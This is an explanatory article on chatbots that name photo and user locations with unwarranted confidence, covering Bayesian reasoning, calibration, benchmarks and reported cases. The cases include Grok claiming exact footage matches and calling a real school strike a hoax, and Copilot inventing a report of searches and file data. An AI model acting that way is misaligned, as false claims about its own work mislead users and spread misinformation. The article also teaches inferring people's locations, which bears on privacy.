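# Overconfident location inference by chatbots

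## What a clue can show about a place, and what overconfidence means

Geolocation means working out where someone took a photograph, or where a person is, from evidence other than recorded coordinates. People have long done it from road markings, plants and shop signs. Now that chatbots accept images, anyone can ask one to do it, but some chatbots confidently name a city when the evidence barely narrows the location to a continent. How often a chatbot is right is separate from how sure it sounds, and distinguishing the two requires a little probability.

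Suppose one user uploads a photograph of a sunny street with a red, cylindrical, cast-iron postbox on the corner and no legible text, and asks where it is. Another user copies the account name "solecito_92" from a discussion forum and asks where its owner lives. The postbox looks British and the name looks Spanish, but on their own these clues are weak evidence for answering "the United Kingdom" or "Spain".

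### From pixels to a place name

Most current chatbots run on a vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes the usual design. A visual encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for example 16 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, then adjusts each list based on the others, so that the numbers for a patch of red paint also contain some information about the street around it. The language model processes the resulting lists, called "visual tokens", together with the words of the question.

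Some detail is lost in this process. In Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a small network compresses each two-by-two block of these lists into a single token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A picture of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, according to *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well models handle long texts supplied as images. Each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and a shop sign at the far end of the street may fit inside one such square.

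The model then produces its answer one text token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the answer so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The answer "This is Portugal" looks the same whether the model assigned "Portugal" a probability of 40% or 99%. Whether the model adds "probably" before the country name depends on what it learned in training.

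A user can also ask a model how certain it is. The answer, in words or as a number, is the model's stated confidence. One prompt in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) requires two scores from 0 to 10, one for what the model perceived in the image and one for its reasoning. *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses two such scores from 0 to 1 and combines them by their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the lower score. For example, 0.9 for perception and 0.3 for reasoning give 0.45. Separate scores suit geolocation because a model can correctly identify a red postbox and still have little basis for naming a country. But the model generates the scores as text, just as it generates the country's name, so only measurement can show whether they carry any information.

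Answers also differ in how precisely they locate something. *Street-Level Geolocalization Using Multimodal Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses the customary thresholds, under which a guess is correct at street level if it is within 1 km of the true location, at city level within 25 km, at region level within 200 km, at country level within 750 km and at continent level within 2,500 km. These levels are based on distance rather than borders, so a guess of London for a photograph from Paris is correct at "country level" because the two cities are about 340 km apart.

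Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, scored names as well as distances. They asked 25 models for a "speculative guess" at the country, city, neighbourhood and exact location, plus latitude and longitude. The answers were forced, because the prompt required a named place and did not offer "unknown" as an option. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of 2025, named the right country 76.5% of the time and the right city 36.6% of the time, averaged over four sets of photographs. Accuracy depended at least as much on the choice of photographs as on whether the model was naming a country or a city. On pictures that resemble social-media posts, about 85% of which contain some text, the model came within 1 km in 61% of cases. On street views sampled from around the world, it came within 100 km in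 only 11.6%. The same model took both tests, so the gap was mostly due to how much information about location the pictures contained.

### How far a clue should move belief

Bayes' rule puts a number on "how much". In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two candidate places before considering the clue, using their base rates, or how common each place is among the photographs or people in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the clue is in one place than in the other. The posterior odds are the odds a careful reasoner should assign after considering the clue. A clue that is about equally common in both places has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it barely changes the odds, however striking it looks.

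The first example is the account name. The numbers in the table are invented. Of the forum's users, 45% are in the United States, 3% in Mexico, 2% in Spain and 50% elsewhere. The third column gives the share of each group whose account names look Spanish.

| Country | Share of users | Share with a Spanish-looking name | Such users per 100,000 accounts | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 3% | 1,350 | 33% |
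| Mexico | 3% | 50% | 1,500 | 37% |
| Spain | 2% | 50% | 1,000 | 24% |
| Elsewhere | 50% | 0.5% | 250 | 6% |

Out of 100,000 accounts, 4,100 have a Spanish-looking name, and the last column divides each group's count by 4,100. No country's share reaches half. Mexico has the largest share by a narrow margin, and a chatbot that always answered "Mexico" would be wrong about 63 times in 100. It would be wrong about 76 times in 100 if it always answered "Spain", as the language of the name suggests.

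The odds form shows why. The prior odds of Mexico to the United States are 3 to 45, or 1 to 15. The name is 50/3, or about 17, times as likely to come from a Mexican user as from an American one. That is a strong clue by most standards, but it only brings the posterior odds to about 1.1 to 1. Between Mexico and Spain the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 2.

The invented 45% is close to a real figure. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (Jagfeld, Lobban and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 statistic that 49.69% of traffic to Reddit, a large discussion site, came from the United States. If we replace the 45% with that figure and subtract the difference from "elsewhere", the United States and Mexico are almost level at 35% and 36%.

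Narrower groups can have quite different base rates. Jagfeld and colleagues studied Reddit users who report a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and an automatic method placed 81.9% of them in the United States. If that were the base rate, and the other groups shrank in proportion, the probability that solecito_92 lives in the United States would be about 73%, and the probability for Mexico would be about 15%. The 81.9% is doubtful, though, because when two of the researchers checked 100 accounts by hand, they placed 46 in the United States and 42 in other countries. So the correct answer to "where does solecito_92 live?" depends heavily on who uses the forum the name came from, and on how well anybody knows that.

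Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mailbox of a certain design is ten times as likely to appear in a photograph from country A as in one from country B, and that the odds of A versus B were 1 to 20 before anyone looked at the mailbox. Multiplying 1/20 by 10 gives 1/2, so the odds are now 1 to 2. B is still twice as likely as A, and if they are the only candidates, the probability of A is 33%.

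The probability that this is A also depends on the base rate. It is easy to overlook that and read "ten times more likely in A" as "ten to one that this is A", which would be 91%. The mailbox would have to be 180 times more likely in A to raise A from its starting probability to 90%.

The ratio is a fact about mailboxes, so thinking longer doesn't raise it. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a test with 810 photographs at country and street level, found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor web search reliably improved the answers when a picture held few clues. A search can bring in new evidence only if the picture contains something specific enough to search for.

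### Postboxes and alphabets

Real red postboxes are weaker evidence of a British location than their fame suggests. The Postal Museum's *The history of letter boxes* dates the standard British red to 1874, after people complained that the green used from 1859 made the boxes hard to find. Red is also a postbox colour in Portugal, Malta, India, Japan, Canada, South Africa and New Zealand, among others. British-style pillar boxes stand in Malta, Gibraltar, India, Sri Lanka and New Zealand. The Portuguese post office bought one of the cylindrical British designs from a foundry in Derby and later developed its own version. Many of the Portuguese boxes remain in use, so the red cylinder on the sunny street could be in Lisbon.

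After a change of government, post boxes can be repainted but keep their old royal markings. According to the National Museum of Ireland's catalogue entry for *Post box*, a cast-iron box with the symbols of George V, the new Irish state switched its boxes to green in 1922 but found the royal lettering harder to remove because it was part of the metal. Many boxes from before 1922 survive, painted in the Irish post office's green (Letter Box Study Group, 2022). Cyprus painted its British boxes yellow after independence and kept the monarchs' initials. Hong Kong changed its boxes from red to green in 1997, though very few colonial boxes are left there, according to the Colne Valley Postal History Museum.

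Two weak features can therefore combine into a strong clue. Green paint alone fits China and Taiwan as well as Ireland, and a British royal cipher alone most often means the United Kingdom. A British royal cipher under green paint makes Ireland by far the most likely place. To use this clue, a model has to notice both features and know the history.

About 250 million people in Europe and Asia use Cyrillic as the official script of their national languages, and only about half of them live in Russia. If photographs were spread in proportion to those people, and Cyrillic signs were equally common wherever they live, a photograph showing a Cyrillic sign would have a roughly even chance of being from Russia. Individual letters can give more information about the location, which a model misses if it only identifies the script as Cyrillic. Mongolian uses the Russian alphabet with two additions,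 ө and ү, so either letter on a shopfront is good evidence that the text isn't Russian. Serbian also has letters that Russian lacks, such as ђ and ћ.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, sorted 5,111 scenes with readable text by how closely the text identifies a location. In 6.8% of them, the text could appear in many places, such as a global brand name or a generic warning. In 17.9%, it identified a particular place or business, as a street address does. In the remaining 75.3%, the text, such as a local script, narrowed the location to a language or cultural region without naming a place, so in most scenes it was a reason to name a region but a poor reason to name a city. Two people independently sorted a sample of 350 images and agreed on 83.4% of them, so the boundaries between the categories are somewhat unclear. The proportions also reflect how the researchers chose the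 images, which included a large set of street views.

Text can also suggest the wrong region. Li and colleagues give the example of Holland, Michigan, where visible text may evoke the Netherlands while the rest of the scene looks North American.

### Why two signs in one script are not two clues

With several clues, the simplest procedure is to multiply the prior odds by each clue's likelihood ratio. This is correct only if the clues are independent within each country, meaning that the presence of one makes the others no more or less likely. Signs on the same street almost never meet that condition.

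An invented example shows the size of the error. Country C uses the Cyrillic alphabet, and 80% of street photographs there include a Cyrillic sign. Country D uses the Latin alphabet, and 4% of its street photographs include a Cyrillic sign, nearly all from a few immigrant shopping districts. A Cyrillic sign is therefore 20 times as likely in a photograph from C as in one from D, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. If the odds of C against D start at 1 to 20, one Cyrillic sign makes each country 50% likely.

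Then a second Cyrillic sign comes into view. Its weight as evidence depends on how likely it is, given that the first one is there. That probability might be 90% in C and 60% in D, because a street in D with one Cyrillic shopfront is probably in one of those districts, where the neighbouring shops have them too. The second sign's ratio is therefore 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability of C from 50% to 60%. Multiplying by 20 again would wrongly count the signs as separate evidence and give odds of 20 to 1, or 95% for C.

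The shared cause here is the district. In Holland, Michigan, the shared cause is the town's name, so a second Dutch-sounding shopfront would add little to the first. For the forum user, it is the language the person grew up with, so a Spanish-looking account name and posts in Spanish go together in Los Angeles just as they do in Madrid. A chatbot may list five reasons that all stem from one cause, which makes its answer look better supported than it is.

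### Calibration

A chatbot is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the accuracy it achieves at that confidence level, or higher than the evidence warrants. The second test can apply to a single answer if someone can work out what the evidence warrants. With the invented numbers for solecito_92, the clue supports 37% confidence in Mexico, so "Mexico, 90% sure" is overconfident even if the user turns out to live there.

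For most real photographs nobody knows the likelihood ratios, so researchers collect many answers and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. A model is calibrated if the two match, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its share of the answers. Here are five invented answers.

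| Clue in the photograph | Answer | Stated confidence | True country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign with a Paris district number | France | 90% | France |
| Red pillar box | United Kingdom | 90% | Portugal |
| Cyrillic shopfront | Russia | 90% | Mongolia |
| Road sign in Spanish | Mexico | 60% | Mexico |
| Rice terraces | Vietnam | 60% | Philippines |

One of the three answers given at 90% confidence is right, so accuracy is 33% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 57 points. One of the two given at 60% is right, so accuracy is 50% and the gap is 10 points. The expected calibration error is 3/5 × 57 + 2/5 × 10, or about 38 points.

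Five answers are too few to prove much. Two answers can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so the group at 60% would show a gap of at least 10 points even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The group at 90% is stronger evidence, because a perfectly calibrated model would get at most one of the three right less than 3% of the time.

A model can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If the model had given all five answers a probability of 40%, its error would be zero, since two of the five are right, but the probabilities would not help the user distinguish the answer based on the Paris street sign from the one based on the pillar box. Scoring rules, which grade each stated probability against the outcome, can measure that difference.

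### Wrong, too sure, or right by luck

A chatbot can name the wrong place without being overconfident, though people complain about bad location answers as if they all had the same fault. An answer like "Perhaps Mexico, a bit over one chance in three" should be wrong most of the time. Overconfidence is a fault in the stated probability or the tone, and it does harm when the user acts on it, whether or not the particular answer is correct.

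The hardest fault to catch is a right answer reached for a poor reason. A chatbot may correctly place a photograph from Utrecht in the Netherlands only because a shop has a Dutch name. The same reasoning would put a photograph from Holland, Michigan, in the Netherlands. Scores based on distance cannot reveal this fault. Grainge and colleagues had each model write a rationale with its guess, but their accuracy figures depend only on the coordinates and place names, so a lucky guess scores as well as a well-reasoned one.

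A chatbot with a weak clue can abstain, which means giving no answer because the evidence is insufficient. The two human annotators who checked 100 Reddit accounts for Jagfeld and colleagues left 12 without a country because those users had not revealed enough. A refusal also gives no answer, but the reason is a rule that forbids answering however good the evidence is, for instance to protect someone's privacy. A count of unanswered questions alone doesn't distinguish abstentions from refusals.

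The remaining option is to back off, which means answering at a coarser level that the evidence does support. The obvious coarser level is not always the best one. For solecito_92, the clue was linguistic, so the natural step is to widen "Mexico" to "Mexico or Spain", which comes to 61%. "North America" is higher, at about 70% counting only the United States and Mexico.

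## Recorded cases of chatbots naming the wrong place with assurance

Most documented cases come from journalists and fact-checkers who asked a chatbot about a news picture, or found that someone else had, and then traced its origin. Published cases in which the chatbot relied on an account name, a script or a mailbox are rare. None of the cases below involves an account name or a mailbox, and the closest thing to a misleading sign is a slogan on a shirt. This probably reflects what fact-checkers look for. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that solecito_92 lives in Spain, the answer leaves no public trace, and often nobody can check it.

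The wrong answers have a few recurring causes. Sometimes the model gave too much weight to a weak cue, repeated a false caption, or treated a search result about another event as proof. Some cases have more than one cause. Outsiders see only the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning, so these causes are inferred from the evidence each answer cited.

### Weak cues given too much weight

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten photographs by news photographers and asked them to confirm that each picture was real and to identify its location, date and source. According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, had the location, date and photographer all correct. The models did better on location than on date or photographer, so their accuracy on location alone was higher than 5%.

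One photograph showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, analysed it in a mode called Deep Research. It picked up several useful clues, including a car's number plate, the style of the buildings and the flood itself. But one person's shirt read "Venice Beach", and Grok narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. The other clues suggested Europe, so it answered that the picture showed floods in Venice, Italy. The true place was easy to establish, because the Associated Press had published the photograph with a caption, and a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture, finds it in news articles.

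Venice Beach shirts are souvenirs of California that people wear in many countries. One is about as likely to turn up in Valencia as in Venice, so its likelihood ratio between those two cities is near 1. Grok used the shirt to draw up its list of candidates, which left out Valencia. The better clues could then only help it choose between two wrong answers, California and Italy. They ruled out California, which made Italy look well supported.

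Perplexity, an AI search service, started from many of the same clues and got the right answer. It identified the number plate as Spanish, along with the stucco walls and muddy brown water, then searched for the Valencia floods and found the place, date and photographer. This is weak evidence for its method, because Perplexity's Pro Search got only this one of the ten photographs completely right.

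Across the test, CJR observed that later steps often built on an earlier wrong conclusion, and that models that got the location wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too. Models gave more answers with Deep Research or a similar setting turned on, but not necessarily more correct ones. Without it, they were more likely to decline or express uncertainty.

A picture's main subject can also be a weak cue to its location. Al-Monitor (2025) describes a photograph of a starving child that a photographer for the news agency AFP took in Gaza in July 2025. Grok placed it in Yemen in 2016. Diesbach, a researcher quoted in the article, said that such a photograph could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine. A calibrated answer based only on the picture would have been close to his list.

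In other cases the model had the right country or city but added detail that the picture didn't support. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that when the investigative group Bellingcat tested chatbots on a photograph of Noordwijk, a Dutch seaside town, many of them noticed a Ferris wheel and named a different Dutch seaside town. ChatGPT made a similar error in PetaPixel's trial of eight photographs, *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo*. Shown a small harbour at sunset, it ruled out Europe, correctly identified the coast of Maine and then named "specifically the waterfront at Southwest Harbor". It cited fishing shacks, moored boats and a sheltered cove, which were reasonable evidence for Maine but fit many harbours there. The photographer said the real harbour was a couple of dozen miles away.

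In the same trial, ChatGPT correctly identified a snowy hillside of apartment blocks as being in Istanbul, but when the tester pressed it for the exact area, it confidently named the wrong district.

### False captions repeated as findings

In March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Iran was firing missiles at Israel at the time, and someone posted a video of the Glasgow fire on X with a caption about "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv. When asked about the video, Grok answered that it showed "firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building", largely restating the caption.

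In *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact matched the clip to a video from Vyro Media that the BBC had also used. It also traced a photograph of the fire to a street near the station. Grok had repeatedly told another user that this genuine photograph was AI-generated.

A caption is usually decent evidence of where a video was filmed, since most people who post holiday videos label them correctly. But people tend to ask chatbots to verify posts they already doubt, and false captions are much more common among those posts. False captions are also more likely than accurate ones to name a place in the news. During a missile attack on Israel, the caption "Tel Aviv" on a video of a burning building was therefore weaker evidence of its location than "Glasgow" would have been.

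ChatGPT gave a more detailed answer about the same fire. It stated that the video matched footage that the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on 26 October 2024, and that it showed a residential building on "Corkidi Street" in Tel Aviv. The match was false, although the outlet, street and date made it look like the result of a successful search. One of Google's Gemini models also dated the footage to October 2024. A user who asked both chatbots might have taken the shared month as confirmation, but the second answer would add little evidence if both came from the same source.

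ChatGPT's answer comes from a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They asked again after publication to see whether the article had changed the answers. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. A single recorded error can cover several models, so the number of wrong answers is higher than 39.

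The largest group of errors concerns fake pictures that the models called real. At least seven entries, including the Glasgow fire, concern genuine footage that a model put in the wrong place. The other six are:

| What the footage showed | Wrong answer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A gas explosion in Russia | A large fire in Belfast | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok |
| A Corpus Christi procession in Poland | A protest in Southampton | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
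| A traffic jam in Armenia | People trying to leave Crimea | Grok |
| The same traffic jam | The Burning Man festival in Nevada | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Spanish football fans | A protest in Albania | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok |
| A 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia | A fire in Tel Aviv | Grok |
| A Gujarati community event in Blackburn | A parish council meeting in Handforth | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Some of these answers probably came from the false claim that Full Fact was checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a religious procession a protest over one particular death in Southampton, which the picture wouldn't suggest without a hint from the question or the post. For the answers naming Burning Man and Handforth, the model may instead have filled in a famous event that roughly resembled the picture, a long queue of vehicles in one case and a community meeting in the other, which also overreads a weak cue.

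OpenAI and Google both objected to the trial. OpenAI noted that Full Fact had used its programming interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that the prompts contained links to social-media posts instead of the image or video files. If ChatGPT had only a link, it may have given the Glasgow answer without processing the video, so "Corkidi Street" may not be a misreading of the picture. But a model without the picture has even less basis for naming a street, so the objection doesn't excuse the answer's confidence.

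Google said that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online. In Full Fact's trial, Grok and one of the Gemini models corrected some of their answers by citing Full Fact's articles. Google's retest is therefore weak evidence of how the website would have answered when the claims were new.

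### Search results about a different event

Many chatbots search for a picture by first describing it in words, which loses most of what makes the picture unique. In the Tow Center test, OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a photograph of a house in Morocco after the September 2023 earthquake for one taken in Ukraine during the early weeks of the Russian invasion. CJR set the picture beside one of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv and noted that the same phrase, "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen", describes both.

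A reverse image search can find the same photograph, which is nearly conclusive evidence once someone has established where that photograph comes from. Searching for a description finds photographs of similar things. If the description is of a collapsed ceiling, a match is about equally likely for any place where a ceiling has collapsed, so it barely helps to tell those places apart. *AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a comparison of six geolocation tools by fact-checkers for the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), also notes that searching from a wrong first guess easily turns up more material that seems to support it.

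The best-documented case involves a video of a wrecked school in Minab, in southern Iran. It spread on X on 28 February 2026, the day Israel and the United States began their attack on Iran. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chandra (2026) followed Grok's replies to users who asked about the video. One user had asked Grok to identify the time and place and to "be precise".

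Grok first answered that the video showed the aftermath of the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, on 16 December 2014. It cited crowds, rubble, smoke and bystanders, which it said matched verified footage from the BBC, NBC and CNN. When a user asked for proof, it linked to a 2014 NBC broadcast, but the footage looked nothing like the video. A user pointed this out, and Grok replied that the two were identical: "Crowds, damaged building, smoke, debris, silver car—all match exactly." It added that no American or Israeli strike had hit an Iranian school.

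Grok told other users instead that the video came from Kabul, where the Afghan branch of Islamic State had attacked a school in May 2021, and that the supposed news from Iran came only from Iranian state media. Later it told a user in Spanish that the footage was from Minab after all and matched the day's event "100%", citing the ruined building, the smoke, the rescuers and several news reports. All of this happened within about a day.

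The Minab answer was correct. Nilo Tabrizy, an investigative reporter, matched the building in the video to exact coordinates in the town, and the BBC separately verified footage of the explosion. According to Iran, at least 153 people died. Because Grok got the location wrong, its replies to users described a real attack on a school as a hoax.

Grok cited nearly the same clues for Peshawar and for Minab. Almost any video of a bombed school shows a damaged building, smoke and a crowd, so these features don't distinguish one attack from another, and a silver car hardly helps. Old footage often recirculates during wars, so it was reasonable to check Peshawar and Kabul. An exact match with footage from 2014 would have settled the question, but Grok claimed an exact match when it had only a general resemblance.

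The three answers also prove overconfidence even if we don't know where the school was. They contradict one another, so at most one could be right, yet the chatbot gave all three with near-certainty. A user who asked only once would have seen nothing in the reply to reveal the conflict.

When users accused Grok of lying, it replied that it was "just updating on verification". This was partly reasonable, because news organisations were verifying the attack during those hours, and a careful reasoner would also have changed its estimate. But a careful reasoner would have started with much lower confidence, which the new reports could then have raised or reduced.

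ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) reviewed how X users turned to Grok during the same war and found that Grok's answers varied with the wording and language of the question. This may have played a part in the Minab case, where the correct answer was in Spanish, but the timing could explain the difference equally well.

A chatbot that corrects itself in one conversation may repeat the error in the next. In July 2025 Grok identified a photograph of a girl in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl fleeing Islamic State in Iraq. It then corrected itself, saying that the image was current and had no match from 2014. Later it returned to its first answer and called it "confirmed", according to *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* by the Australian news agency AAP. AAP could tell which answer was right because its photo library holds other pictures of the same girl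 that an Associated Press photographer took on 26 July 2025.

In the Tow Center test, Microsoft's Copilot placed a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, and named the photographer as "John Smith" and the date as 23 June 2025. Its report cited location data from the image file, three reverse image searches, an analysis of the shadows and a check of American copyright records. The file was a screenshot with no location data, and CJR concluded that Copilot had made the report up. 澎湃新闻 found a milder problem in its 2026 comparison, where models sometimes claimed to have used map tools that they may not have had full access to. ChatGPT later acknowledged that it had not actually run a terrain match in Google Earth.

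### Why collected failures give no error rate

The error rate in most of these cases can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many answers the chatbots gave. Full Fact reports 39 errors but not how many questions were asked. Assuming each of the 33 errors from before publication concerned a separate claim, at least one of the five models would have made a major error on 55% of the claims if the reporters had asked about 60, or 11% if they had asked about 300. Either figure would apply only to claims that a fact-checker had found worth investigating, which are harder than the average question about a photograph.

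The Tow Center test does have a known total of 280 answers, but they are repeated attempts at only ten photographs, so they contain much less information than answers about 280 different photographs would. The researchers also chose the kind of news events that often attract misinformation.

Grok appears in most of the cases above, but this doesn't show that it is the least accurate chatbot, because it answers users in public on X, where journalists can find its replies and compare them with others. Wrong answers in private ChatGPT conversations usually stay private. The cases also become outdated quickly, since companies have replaced many of the models involved. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (October 2026), Postma and Ramalho reported marked improvements on photographs that had never been online, though no model was foolproof.

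Even a complete count of wrong answers would not measure overconfidence, because calibration also depends on the right answers. Journalists have little reason to report confident answers that are correct, or wrong answers that come with a warning. PetaPixel did report one wrong answer that was suitably cautious given the evidence. ChatGPT guessed that a cemetery was in northern England, offered one in Manchester as a comparison and said it couldn't be certain of the site. The cemetery was in Birmingham, about 70 miles from Manchester.

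In a test by 澎湃新闻, fact-checkers gave each tool ten photographs from ten countries, once each. ChatGPT came within 1 km on six of them. One photograph showed a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a clear bus-stop sign and a landmark. The fact-checkers had rated it the easiest of the ten, but Gemini placed it in Japan. Because the prompt required coordinates for every photograph, the test recorded a large error but not how confident Gemini was.

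## The case for committing to a best guess

Allowing a chatbot to name a place only when it is nearly certain might prevent errors like these, but it would also hold back many good answers, because most photographs contain some evidence of their location and few contain proof. The opposing view is that a chatbot should always name the most likely place, as precisely as it can. On this view, small clues carry information, experts win by combining them, and a user can check a definite guess but can do little with a vague one.

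### Poles, signposts and road markings

The experts here are players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a random Google Street View scene and mark its location on a world map. They earn more points the closer they get. The best players look at road signs, car models, shop signs, types of tree and the design of the pavement, according to Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online* (2026). Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) trained a model to play the game, and their paper, *PIGEON*, also lists road markings and utility posts among the features that professionals consider important.

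Poles and signposts help identify a location because a power company or road authority tends to buy one design in bulk and install it across its whole territory, so the design can change at a border where the hills and trees stay the same. Road markings also follow official standards. A yellow centre line is normal in North America but rare in Europe, where Norway is the main exception, so a yellow line in a scene that already looks Scandinavian is strong evidence for Norway.

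Several such clues together can identify a country when no single one could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries A and B are equally likely, and that a scene contains a pole design, a style of edge line and a reddish soil that are each three times as likely in A. Any one of these clues alone raises the probability of A to 75%. If the clues are independent within each country, all three together make A 27 times as likely as B, which is a probability of 96%. They are plausibly independent because the power company, the road authority and the local geology have little to do with one another. Signs on the same street tend to give the same information, so a player who has read one will usually learn more from the nearest pole than from a second sign.

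Haas and colleagues measured how much extra views of a scene improve location guesses. A simplified version of their model named the right country 74.7% of the time when it saw one picture of each place. With four pictures covering all directions around the camera, it reached 87.6%, and its median error fell from 131 km to 61 km. Some of that gain may come from a single decisive clue in one of the extra pictures, so not all of it is evidence that combining small clues helps.

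Top GeoGuessr players need very little time to make an accurate guess. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026) collected 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups. With one minute allowed per round, the better of the two finalists' pins averaged 4,770 points out of 5,000. The best of 23 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352. When it could not move along the street, it scored 4,646 while viewing a median of 31% of the surrounding scene. The comparison favors the humans, because the models had to state coordinates without a map and the human score uses the better of two players' pins.

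Even an almost empty scene can contain enough evidence to name a country. Popular Science's reporter gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a photograph of a Russian road that showed little except trees and road markings. All three named Russia, and none could be more precise. That was still better than giving no answer, although this is only one photograph and Russia is so large that it would be a fair guess for many empty roads.

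People also read too much into clues. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes his own wrong guess about a Street View scene. A shop sign read "ADULTOS", and a nearby church looked Spanish. He thought the trees looked too temperate for Latin America, so he guessed Spain, but the scene was in Argentina.

The sign and the church did little to separate the two countries, because Argentina is also Spanish-speaking and has Spanish-looking churches. The word is also spelled the same way in Portuguese. That left the trees as the remaining evidence, and Alexander used them to rule out all of Latin America, although much of Argentina has a temperate climate.

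GeoGuessr reveals the true location after every round, so a player who misreads a clue finds out at once and can remember it next time. Experts probably learn how reliable each clue is largely through this feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot where a photo was taken usually gets no such correction.

### The o3 trials and Bellingcat's first tests

Early chatbots did poorly at geolocation. Dennis Kovtun of Bellingcat tried Microsoft's Bing AI and Google's Bard and found serious drawbacks in both, according to GIJN's *Case Studies*. Many people first noticed an improvement in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which could crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasoned.

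In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) describes giving o3 a photograph of a house with a picket fence, some hills and a bit of road, taken from a bar in El Granada, a small town on the Californian coast. After nearly seven minutes, o3 answered Cambria, about 200 miles away, and offered the El Granada area as its next guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "a small to mid-sized California coastal town". Gemini 2.5 Pro named the patio of a particular restaurant in Cayucos, which Willison called "confidently incorrect".

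Claude's answer was true but fit dozens of towns, so a user who needed the exact place would still have to list them. Anyone could compare the photograph with pictures of the restaurant and see that Gemini's answer was false. The answer from o3 was arguably the most useful of the three, because it gave the user one place to check and another to try next.

Willison later learned that o3 had access to his rough location, which it gave as Half Moon Bay, next to El Granada. That information may therefore have influenced the second guess. He also tried photographs from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of miles from his home, and found the answers convincing.

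In a remark that Willison (2025) reposted, Bellingcat founder Eliot Higgins compared the new models to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster but still requires the cook to check the result. This suits investigators, whose job includes checking locations, but is less reassuring for people who ask a chatbot because they have no other way to check.

Alexander's own trial used harder pictures and a long prompt by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had reported that o3 could identify the exact beach in a photograph of sand and grey sky. In the prompt, Piper tells the model to note the colour, arm and base of every pole, and to list every place where a feature occurs, not just the one where it is most common. She also warns the model that its first guesses are "sticky". Alexander took screenshots of the pictures and re-saved them to rule out hidden location data. Only the first picture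 was available online.

| Picture | o3's first guess | True location |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Llano Estacado, a region of Texas and New Mexico | In that region, about 110 miles from the exact point o3 chose |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep | As guessed |
| Student's bedroom | Ohio State University, offered as a typical example | Sonoma State University, California |
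| Close-up of a lawn | Pacific Northwest | Westland, Michigan |
| Close-up of a brown river | The Ganges near Varanasi, India | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand |
| Suburban house | Richfield, Minnesota | Westland, Michigan |

The house had more clues than the plain, but o3 did worse on it. o3 estimated about a 40% chance that the house was within 15 km of its guess, and about a 10% chance that it was in Michigan or Ontario. Alexander looked up the street in Richfield and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood. Minnesota was therefore a reasonable guess, but 40% looks too high for such a small area when several states have similar streets.

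o3 ranked the Mekong only fourth for the river picture, at about 10%, partly because dams have recently made its water less brown. When Alexander ran the prompt again and added that the picture dated from 2008, o3 ranked the Mekong first, though it chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, more than 1,000 miles from the right one.

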